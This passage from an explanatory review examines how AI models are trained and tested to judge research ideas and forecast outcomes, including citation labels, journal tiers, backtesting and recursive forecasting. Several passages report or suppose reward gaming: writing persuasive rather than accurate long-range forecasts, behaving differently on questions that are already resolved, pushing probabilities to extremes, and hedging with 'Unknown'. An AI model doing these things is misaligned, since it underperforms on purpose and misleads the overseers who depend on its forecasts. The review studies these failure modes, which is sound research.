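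Now suppose B is twice as good, so that 4% of its readers cite it. B can then expect 40 citations and A can expect 60. The gap is 20, or 33% of the higher count, so the pair still qualifies for training, and training rewards the model for picking the worse paper. A wide gap in citations makes it less likely that the order is due to chance, but does not remove a systematic advantage such as A's larger readership.

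Scientific Judge never receives the authors' names, so their visibility can bias it only through the text. If visibility were unrelated to the text, it would favor the better paper about as often as the worse one, and over 700,000 pairs it would act mostly as noise. But famous laboratories may write about larger experiments or more fashionable topics, and a model can learn to favor those features.

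Matching pairs by field and date removes the advantage of age and of working in a heavily cited field. It leaves the example above untouched, because A and B already share a field and a month. Tong and colleagues therefore ran two stricter tests:

- In 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and appeared in the same quarter and subfield.
- In 245 pairs, the titles and abstracts were similar enough, according to a text-comparison model, to count as the same topic.

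In both tests, the two Qwen3 judges beat their untrained versions by 8 to 12 points, compared with 13 and 19 points on the main test. The judges have therefore learned something beyond recognizing the work of famous professors or picking the hotter topic. The objection still partly holds, because neither test controls for both fame and topic. A professor's two papers can differ in co-authors, publicity and how fashionable their subjects are, and papers on similar topics can come from authors who differ greatly in fame.

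Fashion is the hardest part of these labels to remove because it is partly predictable. In PreScience, topics whose papers had already collected many citations tended to gain a larger share of later papers, with a correlation of 0.61 across 202 topics. A model can therefore earn its reward by predicting which topics will attract attention, without judging whether researchers would learn more by studying other topics.

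### Journal tiers

Editors decide on a paper before it has had time to become well known, so their decisions avoid some of these problems. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* for training on editors' decisions instead of citations. Their "institutional traces" are the record of what a field published, where, and how prestigious the journal was. Individual reviewers agree with each other only slightly more than they would by chance, but the team hopes that thousands of their decisions together provide a usable signal.

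They sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", and labelled each article with its journal's tier. They used a language model to rewrite each article as a pitch of 120 to 150 words, without results or names, then fine-tuned three small models for each field on 2,000 to 5,600 labelled pitches. The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers in each tier, so random guessing would be 25% accurate.

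The best model for each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). Without fine-tuning, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 34% across the eight fields and GPT-5.5 averaged 31%. In management, the best fine-tuned model scored 59.2%. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members scored 36.2% individually, and their majority vote was right on 41.6% of pitches, excluding ties. The models were more accurate when they were more confident, averaging 94.6% on the tenth of pitches where their confidence was highest.

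The four-tier test exaggerates how much better the fine-tuned models judge ideas. Models without fine-tuning tend to be lenient, and six of the 11 tested in management never called a pitch "limited". A model can rank pitches sensibly and still score badly because its standards are too low. Comparing two pitches at a time removes this problem. On 300 such pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% after, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3%. The fine-tuned model's lead over Gemini was 7 points here and 16 points on the four-tier test. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but much of what fine-tuning taught seems to be where a field sets the boundaries between tiers.

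The models may also have learned which topics belong to which journals. When the team tried a prompt that named journal lists, untrained models often matched a pitch to a type of journal by its style and topic instead of judging the idea. A fine-tuned model could do the same even if the prompt named none. For example, the database lists some tourism journals under sociology. If these are in a low tier, a model could predict that tier simply because a pitch is about hotels.

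A model needs the labels to learn which surface cues go with which tier, so Gong and colleagues are not convincing when they reply that untrained models would not be near chance if surface cues were enough. The transfer results also suggest knowledge specific to each field, since models fine-tuned on management averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields. Results on a shorter version of the pitches support the team's view more strongly. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still scored 49.2%, down from 55.0%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

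Journal tiers are not entirely independent of citations either. In seven of the eight fields, Gong and colleagues checked their tiers against evidence that included the journals' citation rates. They acknowledge that models trained on publication records may inherit reviewers' known bias toward incremental work and dominant approaches, which would be a serious flaw in a model meant to find neglected problems.

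Reinforcement learning with written reasoning helped less here than it did with citations. In management, it reached 40.3%, compared with 55% to 59% for plain fine-tuning on labels. The team thinks this suggests that such judgment is tacit, meaning that people can exercise it but not explain it. The amount of data may also explain the weaker result, since Tong and colleagues had about 160 times as many training examples.

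### What the authors would do next

Trehan and Chopra test a model by asking it to choose the next step for a project that has just finished, and they use no measure of success. They object that citation labels, including those in TastyBench and Scientific Judge, reflect prestige and arrive years late. Choosing a next step is also closer to the decision a researcher faces.

The study used 19 machine-learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026, most of them from established groups. A language model extracted each paper's research goal, tested hypotheses and main results. The model under test then chose between two directions for future work, one recommended in the paper itself and the other taken from a similar paper's future-work section after a check that it was plausible and different. This gave 80 pairs, and eight models judged each pair in both orders.

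Author alignment, the share of pairs in which a model chose the authors' direction in both orders, ranged from 45.0% to 67.5%. Stable divergence, Trehan and Chopra's term for choosing the other direction in both orders, ranged from 15.0% to 36.2%. In the remaining pairs, the model's choice changed with the order.

They do not call the authors' choice correct, because nobody knows whether it was. The alternative is another team's real proposal and may be the better idea. No one carried out both directions to compare them, and authors may recommend a direction for other reasons, such as already having the skills and equipment for it. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the alternative. It is unclear from the data whether those models share a bias or the authors chose the weaker direction.

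One disagreement concerned a lightweight way to adapt a language model without changing its weights. The authors wanted to build the method into existing software. GPT-5.2 Pro classified that as engineering and chose testing whether the method generalizes, while Gemini 3 Pro, like the authors, chose practical use as the most valuable next step. Both are reasonable views about what research is for, and no later result would prove either wrong.

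A small pilot suggests that people disagree with authors too. Ten participants gave 95 answers on 23 of the pairs and chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable to the models' alignment scores, because each participant saw a pair in only one order. Averaging the models' choices over both orders gives figures on a similar scale: the most aligned model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the authors' direction 76% of the time, and the least aligned somewhere between 54% and 59%. The participants' rate falls within that range, but they judged fewer than a third of the pairs.

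Trehan and Chopra use these choices to describe models' preferences, not to train models. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was closer in wording and meaning to the description of their project than the alternative was, so always picking the closer option would match the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the eight models did. A model rewarded for agreeing with authors could learn this rule and recommend whatever most resembles the work already done.

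## Training on outcomes that take months to arrive

Proxy labels appeal to developers partly because the real outcomes of research take so long to arrive. Training on real outcomes is difficult in practice because the model that made a prediction may no longer be in use when the result arrives, and each question yields only one result, however long the wait.

Researchers have proposed two remedies. One uses backtesting for training as well as testing. The other, recursive forecasting, trains each forecast on the model's own next forecast and uses the real outcome only at the end.

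### The label can outlast the model

Suppose a model predicts in January whether a research project will succeed, and the project ends in July. Reinforcement learning could then make the reasoning behind the forecast more or less likely, depending on whether the forecast was correct. But by July the developer may have replaced the model, which leaves little reason to update it.

The question and its outcome can still help train a successor model, but only for a while. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that any fixed set of forecasting questions loses value as models with later training cutoffs come into use.

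Models can be trained on outcomes that arrive after a short delay. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small open models on questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a given range. Each evening the system collected up to 500 questions, and a model searched the web and made four forecasts for each. The system stored the forecasts with their reasoning, looked up the outcomes the following evening, added the rewards and updated the model. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days of training.

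Even with a one-day wait, about 36% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work. If projects took six months, the same loop would store half a year of forecasts before its first update.

### Training on a past the model has not seen

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, avoid the wait by training on events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff. Their procedure has four steps:

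1. The team freezes a collection of news articles at a chosen date and generates a yes-or-no question about an event expected after it. The model sees only articles published by that date.
2. The model writes four separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability.
3. A second language model reads later news and determines whether the event happened. It never sees the forecasts, and the team discards questions that it cannot settle with confidence.
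4. Each forecast p earns a logarithmic score, ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not. Training then favors the reasoning behind forecasts that beat the group's average.

The third step can happen before training starts, because the events are already over. Each question still has only one outcome, which can reward the wrong forecast. Suppose events of some kind happen 30% of the time and the model's four forecasts are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The table shows each forecast's score relative to the group's average.

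| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average over many such events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −0.61 | +0.32 | +0.05 |
| 0.3 | −0.20 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| 0.5 | +0.31 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| 0.6 | +0.49 | −0.37 | −0.11 |

If the event happens, training favors a forecast of 0.6 over one of 0.3, even though 0.3 was the best estimate. The 0.3 forecast scores better only over many similar events. Sampling more forecasts for the same event would not fix this, because they would all be scored against the same outcome.

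Some training algorithms, such as Mule and colleagues' DAPO, also divide these relative scores by their spread. In this example the scores are more spread out when the event happens, so dividing shrinks them more in that case, and 0.2 then scores higher on average than 0.3. *AlphaBet* shows mathematically that the division shifts the probability a model learns to state unless the spread is the same for every outcome. In its experiments, the division made Brier scores worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. Turtel and colleagues subtract the average but do not divide by the spread.

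### How much did the forecasts improve?

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions dated from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on two sets of questions from February 2025 onward. One has 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, a forecasting site, and the other has 500 that the team generated the same way as the training questions. Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

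| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven untrained forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The paper's headline result comes from the Metaculus questions, where the Brier score improved by 27% and the calibration error fell by half. On the generated questions, the Brier score improved by 19% and the calibration error fell by about two thirds. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size on both sets.

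The untrained model's score was poor, since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Much of the gain could also have come from more sensible probabilities rather than a better sense of which events were likely. An average gap of 0.218 between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies adds at least 0.218² ≈ 0.047 to the Brier score. Correcting the untrained model's probabilities, without changing which events it considered more likely, would therefore lower its Metaculus score to about 0.20.

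The comparison also lacks a forecaster that gives the same base rate for every question. If 23% of the Metaculus events happened, such a forecaster would match the trained model's 0.179. That rate is plausible, since Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, reports 18.8% for comparable questions in an early 2025 Metaculus tournament.

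All of these questions are about world events such as elections, economic figures and company decisions, and most resolve within days or weeks. The study is evidence that training on late outcomes works, but it did not test whether the skill extends to research results. News is also an awkward source of research questions because, as Chandak and colleagues observe, it often reports scientific breakthroughs late, so a model can end up "predicting" something that is already public.

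### More questions, or more from each question

Other teams have improved forecasts by reinforcement learning on past events. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters matched OpenAI's o1 on prediction-market questions. Mantic trained a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions. The model's average score on a later Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models in the comparison. On that scale, perfect foresight scores 100, answering 50% scores 0, and always answering 18.8% scores 22.3.

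Mantic's result is weaker evidence about forecasting the future than it may seem. The test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions ran to December 2025, so the model had trained on events later than some of those it had to forecast.

To get more questions than prediction markets provide, Chandak and colleagues used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become a country's next prime minister. Wrong reasoning is much less likely to produce the right name by luck than the right answer to a yes-or-no question.

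On questions with open answers, a model rewarded only with a version of the Brier score answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because an uncertain guess earned little even if it was right. Adding a separate reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4%. In training research taste, a proper scoring rule can therefore produce honest forecasts and still discourage a model from proposing unlikely ideas.

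AlphaBet gets more training out of each event by asking about it on several dates before it resolves. Its 1,028 events gave 3,965 forecasting tasks. Tasks about the same event have different news available but are scored against the same outcome. Training on several dates per event instead of one improved the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626. These scores are higher than those above because many questions have several possible answers, and the squared errors are summed over all of them. The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event resolved, but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

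The extra dates helped most where feedback is slowest, which is encouraging for research. But they add no new outcomes, so if a thousand events all come from an unusual year, a model asked about each of them four times is still trained only on outcomes from that year.

Training can also include the search for evidence. In AlphaBet, other models forecast slightly better, by 0.011 to 0.016 in Brier score, when they used articles found by the trained model instead of the untrained one. The gain from the trained model's better use of the same articles was larger, about 0.06. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also used more than 2,100 prediction-market questions to train a model that does its own searching. The model's calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast.

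### Noise, cutoffs and easy rewards

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists three difficulties that set forecasting apart from mathematics or programming. The first is that outcomes are noisy and similar events are rare. Presidential elections, for example, happen every few years, and each has its own circumstances. Research projects have the same problem, since a field may try a particular kind of idea only a few times.

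The second difficulty is that the model's knowledge cutoff limits how long a backtested question can run. If the cutoff was W months ago and a question takes h months to resolve, the question has to start within the first W − h months after the cutoff. With a cutoff twelve months ago, one-month questions can start any time in the first eleven months, but nine-month questions can start only in the first three. An eighteen-month question would have to start before the cutoff, so the model's training data would already cover some of what happened after the question started.

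Using an older model lengthens this window, but the model will be weaker and know less about recent developments. Lee and colleagues suggest training instead on older outcomes that models recall badly, and give Wen and colleagues' pairs of research ideas as an example. A model may know two papers without remembering which method performed better. This seems to work, since GPT-4.1 improved when trained on pairs from before its cutoff.

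The third difficulty is that a model trained repeatedly on the same questions can raise its reward by moving its answers towards 0 or 1 without finding better reasons. Lee and colleagues propose additional rewards for good reasoning or for correct answers to related questions. But rewarding good reasoning requires somebody to judge it, and outcome labels were meant to avoid that.

They also discuss cases where no outcome is available yet. A later forecast, from a market or the model itself, could then serve as the label for an earlier one because it draws on more information. Recursive forecasting builds on the same idea.

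### Forecasting the next forecast

*Recursive forecasting* (Arun, April 2026), a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, starts from a problem of elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has. Suppose training checks forecasts against real outcomes only if these arrive within a month, while another model immediately grades longer forecasts on how good they look. A model that pursues this reward will forecast accurately one month ahead, but three months ahead it may write something polished and persuasive, even if it could have been accurate.

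Research judgment is especially prone to this problem. If a developer asks a model which research direction will have succeeded in two years and a grader scores the answer the same day, the grader rewards the model for making a convincing case.

Arun proposes replacing one long forecast with a chain of short ones. For example, a model could make forecasts in months 0, 2 and 4 of a six-month research project. In month 4, it estimates the probability that the project will succeed. In month 2, it predicts its month 4 forecast, and in month 0, it predicts its month 2 forecast. Each forecast is rewarded two months later, and only the month 4 forecast is scored against the real outcome.

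The chain should reward honest forecasts because the last forecast has to match the actual outcome. The best forecast in month 2 is the average of the probabilities the model might reasonably state in month 4, and this average is also the best estimate the model can make in month 2 of the chance of success. The same is true in month 0. Suppose a pilot experiment in month 2 has a 50% chance of going well. If the probability of success would be 0.55 after a good pilot and 0.25 after a bad one, the right forecast in month 0 is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.40.

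The later forecast is also a less noisy label than the outcome. At a probability of 0.40, the outcome has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, while the forecast in month 2 has a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.05 would take 96 outcomes of similar projects but nine later forecasts. This advantage depends on the later forecasts being right on average, and checking that requires real outcomes.

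### When does the outcome reach the first forecast?

Arun compares the proposal to temporal-difference learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods that update an estimate towards the next estimate instead of waiting for the end. The update is

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α[r + γV(s′)].

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current state s, s′ is the next state, r is the reward received between them, γ is the discount on later rewards, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. For a forecast, V(s) is the stated probability of success. There is no reward before the end and no discount, so r is 0 and γ is 1, and each update moves the forecast a fraction α of the way to the next one.

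Suppose the model's forecasts for the project are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, the project succeeds, and α is 0.2.

| Forecast made in | Forecast | Target | Target arrives in | Updated forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Month 2 | 0.43 |
| Month 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 | Month 4 | 0.58 |
| Month 4 | 0.70 | 1 | Month 6 | 0.76 |

The good pilot raised the next forecast to 0.55, which moved the first forecast to 0.43 in month 2. The project's success has not yet affected the first forecast, which would be the same if the project had failed.

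Suppose that similar projects follow one after another and the model keeps a separate forecast for each stage. In the second project, the month-2 forecast moves towards 0.76, which partly reflects the first project's success. The month-0 forecast moves towards the new month-2 forecast only in the third project, when it reaches 0.491. It would have reached 0.483 if the first project had failed. The first outcome therefore makes a difference of 0.008, or α³, to the month-0 forecast after 14 months. Training directly on the outcome would have made a difference of 0.2 after six months.

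So the chain gives the first forecast a label sooner, but it doesn't reveal the outcome any sooner. In practice, information about the outcome would reach earlier forecasts faster than this, because a language model uses the same weights for every stage, so an update to one forecast also affects the others. A developer could also follow many projects at once. Finished projects would then already have improved the later forecasts used to train a new project's first forecast. The chain also makes replacing models less of a problem, because a model has to stay in training for two months instead of six to learn something from its first forecast.

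### An untested proposal

Arun reports no experiments. He hopes the method would work even before any such training, if the developer explains the rules and the model can already forecast well. A model that seeks reward would then have a reason to forecast accurately at every step. This requires the model to believe the developer will score the forecasts as promised. It also requires a final outcome that nobody has tampered with and that the forecast did not cause. The method would not help with a model that tries to please its reader rather than earn reward.

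Biases can also build up along the chain. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.40 and an optimistic model makes three forecasts, each averaging 0.05 above its target. The target is the next forecast or, for the last one, the real outcome. The last forecast will then average 0.45, the one before it 0.50 and the first 0.55. Arun expects training to correct this, since each biased forecast misses its target. But the first forecast misses its target by only 0.05, even though it is wrong by 0.15, so the correction has to work back from the real outcome.

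### Does backtesting make the chain unnecessary?

A commenter on Arun's post asks why developers wouldn't train on events between the model's cutoff and the present. To cover more years, the commenter suggests, they could train a model on old text and move it forward through history one date at a time. The commenter cites Mantic's work as an example but is unsure how this relates to models that pursue only quick rewards.

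The objection is strong for questions with many precedents. Backtesting can reward accuracy on a nine-month question immediately, so a model no longer learns that only its short-term forecasts are really checked. Several teams have also shown that backtesting improves forecasts, though only for world events.

Past outcomes are less useful for new kinds of research question. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a training method invented this spring will still work on models ten times larger. Past outcomes can show how often earlier methods kept working at larger scale, which is a useful starting point. But no past project used this method, and it may fail for new reasons. A model trained only on old text would also lack the background to understand the method.

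A second weakness is that a model may learn to tell historical questions from those that are still open. If it pursues only quick rewards, it could forecast accurately when the answer is already on record but just write persuasively when the answer is a year away. Nobody has shown that models do this, but backtesting alone would not reveal it.

Recursive forecasting also needs an outcome for its last step. The two methods could work together. AlphaBet already asks about past events on several dates and scores every forecast by the final outcome. Scoring each forecast by the next one instead would show, without a wait of several months, whether a chain of forecasts can teach accurate forecasting.

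| | Backtesting | Recursive forecasting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay before the first update | None, once the outcomes are on record | One step of the chain, such as two months |
| Delay before a real outcome | None | Until the project ends |
| Labels | One outcome per question, for thousands of questions at once | One outcome per question, plus a later forecast for each earlier step |
| Dependence on old data | Needs many similar past questions and background material with reliable dates | Needs no past questions, but needs later forecasts that are right on average |

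Backtesting is the better choice when researchers in a field have asked similar questions before and recorded the answers. Recursive forecasting is more attractive when there are few past outcomes and new ones take a long time to arrive, but having few outcomes also makes it harder to check whether the later forecasts are accurate enough to use as labels.

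## Noise, missing outcomes and leaked answers in the labels

An outcome that arrives in time for training can still mislead the model. The same experiment might have given a different result if repeated, someone may have copied a number wrongly from a table, or a weak team may have executed a good idea badly. Many outcomes never become public, and some reach the model before it makes its prediction.

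### Run-to-run noise

Jaffe and Sherburn measured the noise in the experiments whose scores they asked models to predict. They ran 24 experiments, six from each of four tasks, nine times each with new random seeds, and scored every result afresh because scoring also varies. From the spread of the scores, they calculated that a predictor that always gave an experiment's true average score would still be off by 0.211, on a scale where 1 is the typical change between consecutive scores.

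This estimate leaves out the variation in how a coding agent implements a description. The predictor sees only a description in words, and two correct programs for the same description can score differently because of small differences between them. The 0.211 is therefore a lower bound on the lowest achievable error, and models may have closed more of the gap to a perfect prediction than the estimate of about half. If the lowest achievable error were 0.30, an error of 0.41 would mean that 64% of the gap had been closed. The lowest achievable error is probably higher still in ordinary research, since Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to have low scoring noise.

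The floor also gives a rough estimate of how often noise reverses a comparison. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a perfect predictor misses by σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ on average, so an average miss of 0.211 means that σ is about 0.26. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.26 × √2 ≈ 0.37. If one change is better than another by a full typical step, comparing single runs gives the wrong order only 0.4% of the time. The error rate rises to 9% at half a step and 25% at a quarter of a step. Averaging nine runs of each change would reduce the 25% to about 2%.

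Noise therefore makes labels unreliable mainly for close comparisons. A trainer can drop those comparisons, as Mule and colleagues did with near ties, but researchers often need help choosing between closely matched options.

Some logs also contain fewer reruns than others. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured the run-to-run spread in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. A training set built from such a model's logs would consist mostly of single runs.

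### Wrong labels

Turning a published result into a label can also introduce errors. Wen and colleagues had a language model read the results tables, then paid 16 students to check the test pairs. Students earned $5 per pair. If a colleague later found a mistake in one, the student lost $3 and the colleague earned an extra $3. In each of four rounds, new annotators rechecked 400 random pairs. They found wrong labels in 11% of the pairs in the first round and 2.5% in the last. With only ten errors found in the last 400 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4.5%, or higher if the annotators missed some.

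The most common mistake was getting the direction of a metric wrong. For example, the language model sometimes recorded lower perplexity as worse, when lower is better. The right direction can also depend on the paper, since a high attack success rate is a good result in a paper about attacking models but a bad one in a paper about defending them. Other errors included scores that did not appear in the paper and comparisons with a method that its authors had deliberately weakened.

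To see what such errors do to a test, suppose that a model's true accuracy is a, and that each label is wrong with probability e, whether or not the model is right. The model gets credit if it is right and the label is correct, or if it is wrong and so is the label:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

Solving for the true accuracy gives

a = (observed accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e).

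With an observed accuracy of 77% and 2.5% of labels wrong, the true accuracy a is 0.745/0.95, or about 78%. At that error rate, wrong labels in the test set hardly change the result. The formula assumes the model gives the same answer in both orders, but allowing for inconsistent answers would add at most about half a point. With an error rate of 11%, the same 77% would imply a true accuracy of about 85%.

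Nobody checked the 6,000 training pairs. Their error rate is probably at least the 11% measured in the test pairs at the first recheck, because one annotator had already corrected the test pairs by then. Random errors at a rate of e = 0.11 multiply a model's measured lead over guessing by 1 − 2e = 0.78. Detecting the lead then takes about 1/0.78² ≈ 1.6 times as many examples, which is feasible when the examples come from published tables.

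Systematic errors are more harmful than random ones. If the extraction often recorded a high attack success rate as a win in papers about defenses, training would teach the model that weak defenses are better. More data would reinforce this error, and the model would be scored as correct on any test set that shared it.

Mule and colleagues checked summaries of methods and found that about 4% were incomplete and about 8% were incorrect. One incomplete summary omitted the loss function its method had introduced. Some of the incorrect summaries had minor errors, such as a wrong output dimension, but one described a nonexistent adversarial component in a system that only fine-tuned an existing language model. If errors were independent across the two summaries in a pair, about 15% of pairs would contain at least one incorrect summary. The team corrected or removed the faulty test summaries but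 did not check the training set in this way.

Their labels also depend on the accuracy of the leaderboards. About 85% of them report a single metric, so one wrong entry can reverse a label. In Wen and colleagues' data, a vote over at least three benchmarks gives some protection against such errors.

Wrong labels also distort the probabilities that a model learns to state. If each label has probability e of being wrong, an event with probability q will be labeled "yes" with probability e + (1 − 2e)q, and a proper scoring rule rewards the model for stating that number instead of q. For an event that is sure to happen, the best forecast is then 97.5% when 2.5% of labels are wrong, and 89% when 11% are.

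The logarithmic rule is especially sensitive, because one wrong label can turn a nearly certain forecast into a very large loss. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, work through a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even a forecaster who knows every one of them can improve her expected score by never going below t or above 1 − t, where

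t = 2e/(1 + 2e).

With 2.5% of labels wrong, t is about 5%, and with 11% wrong it is 18%. A model trained on such labels would learn to understate justified confidence, which a laboratory needs when deciding which experiments to skip. These error rates are realistic, since Paleka and colleagues cite rates of 1% to 5% for questions resolved by an AI search tool.

### Was it the idea or the execution?

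A correct label records how one attempt went, and that attempt may have been a poor test of the idea. Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out ideas from humans and a language model, and tried to keep differences in execution from affecting the comparison. They assigned ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Researchers could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method, and the team reviewed every change. Projects averaged about three changes each for both human and model ideas.

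The excitement score of the model's ideas fell by 1.8 points, while that of the human ideas rose by 0.1. The overall score fell by 2.0 points for the model's ideas and 0.6 for the human ideas. Worse execution probably does not explain the difference. Reviewers rated how faithfully each project had followed its idea, and the averages were 6.5 out of ten for human ideas and 6.4 for the model's. Code quality averaged 3.6 out of five for both.

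The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before execution, many reviewers assumed the method would work when they scored it. Afterwards they could see whether it did, and noticed missing baselines, high computing costs and poor generalization, which they had rarely mentioned before.

Differences between researchers partly cancel out in this evidence, which compares the averages of two groups, but they remain in a training label, which covers a single idea carried out by one researcher. One of the model's ideas proposed having native speakers judge the cultural quality of a system's answers, and an early reviewer called this a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticized the project for lacking human evaluation. This could be the researcher's fault, or the idea may have been too ambitious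 for a three-month project.

The same thing happened to six of the 24 ideas from the model and none of the 19 human ideas. Removing those six did not change the study's conclusions, but their labels still reflect both the idea's merit and what was feasible.

A failed attempt is weaker evidence against an idea when the idea is hard to carry out. Suppose 30% of ideas are sound, a sound idea works in 70% of attempts, and an unsound one seems to work in 5%. If 100 ideas are tried once each, on average 9 sound ideas and 66.5 unsound ones fail, so an idea that fails has a 12% chance of being sound. If a second team tries the idea independently and also fails, the chance drops to 4%.

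Now suppose the idea is so difficult that teams get it to work in only 20% of attempts even if it is sound. After one failure there is still a 27% chance that it is sound, and after two failures 23%. A model trained on such outcomes would learn to give a sound but difficult idea a 20% chance of success. That predicts the next team's chances well, but it is a poor way to judge whether a better team should try the idea.

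Repeated attempts would help separate the two, but they are expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 for an average project, so executing all 43 ideas a second time would have cost about $114,000 before computing costs. Jaffe and Sherburn instead had the same coding agent carry out every experiment, which keeps the level of skill roughly constant. The labels then reflect what that agent can get to work and could change when a better agent replaces it.

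### Results nobody published

Most failed projects leave no public record, so they provide no labels. If researchers withheld failures at the same rate for every kind of idea, a model would overestimate how often ideas work but could still rank them correctly. Suppose researchers try 100 safe ideas, of which 50 work, and 100 risky ideas, of which 20 work. If they publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the published success rates are 90% for safe ideas and 69% for risky ones, both far too high but in the right order.

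The order can change if authors publish failed safe ideas and failed risky ideas at different rates. A safe idea that fails may still serve as a baseline in a paper, while a risky one that fails may leave nothing to report. The table uses assumed publication rates of 40% for failed safe ideas and 5% for failed risky ones.

| | Safe ideas | Risky ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tried | 100 | 100 |
| Worked | 50 | 20 |
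| Worked and published | 45 | 18 |
| Failed and published | 20 | 4 |
| Success rate, all attempts | 50% | 20% |
| Success rate, published attempts | 69% | 82% |

A model trained on the published attempts would learn to prefer risky ideas, even though they work less than half as often as safer ones. A test set drawn from the same literature would make this preference look correct. Correcting the bias requires some knowledge of the unpublished attempts, for example from a laboratory's complete logs.

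Even a planned study loses outcomes. Si and colleagues enrolled 66 researchers, and 43 finished. Nearly all the others left for personal reasons, which should not bias the results much. But the team ended one project because its idea was too vague to carry out without inventing the method, and excluded it from the study. A model learning to judge ideas from these results therefore loses a useful example of a bad one.

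Paleka and colleagues describe a similar gap in questions generated from news. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a generator that reads the news will rarely ask about its revenue later that year. That would have been a reasonable question in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero. An abandoned line of research disappears from later papers in the same way.

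Ideas that nobody has tried have no outcome, which becomes a bigger problem once a laboratory uses a model to decide what to run. If the model gives a certain kind of idea a 10% chance of success when the true rate is 40%, and the laboratory runs only ideas rated above 30%, no result will ever correct the model. The laboratory could run a random 5% of the rejected ideas and count each result 20 times in training, so that it also represents 19 ideas that nobody ran. This removes the bias on average, but a few lucky or unlucky results would have a large effect on the model.

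### How the answer leaks

Leakage makes a model look better than it is, and it does so most when the model has little skill. Suppose a share k of the questions gives away the answer and the model has accuracy a on the rest. Then

observed accuracy = k + (1 − k)a.

If 10% of questions leak their answers, a true accuracy of 55% is measured as 59.5%, and 77% as 79.3%. A small amount of leakage is therefore a serious concern for any result slightly above chance. Wrong labels instead lower measured accuracy, most for a model that is usually right and not at all for one that guesses and scores 50%.

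Training data is one way that answers can leak to a model. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to tell users when a model's answers may become unreliable, but Paleka and colleagues warn that the model may have been trained on later material, because the date may cover only the first stage of training. They tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This suggests but doesn't prove that its training data extended past October, because the press had already discussed a November visit that month. The safest rule is to use only events after the model's release. Leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff is less safe.

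Search can also leak answers, even with a date limit, because a page can change while keeping its original publication date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo in pages from before October 2024 and found one dated January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Preprints carry the same risk, because a date filter may use a paper's first version while the model reads a later revision.

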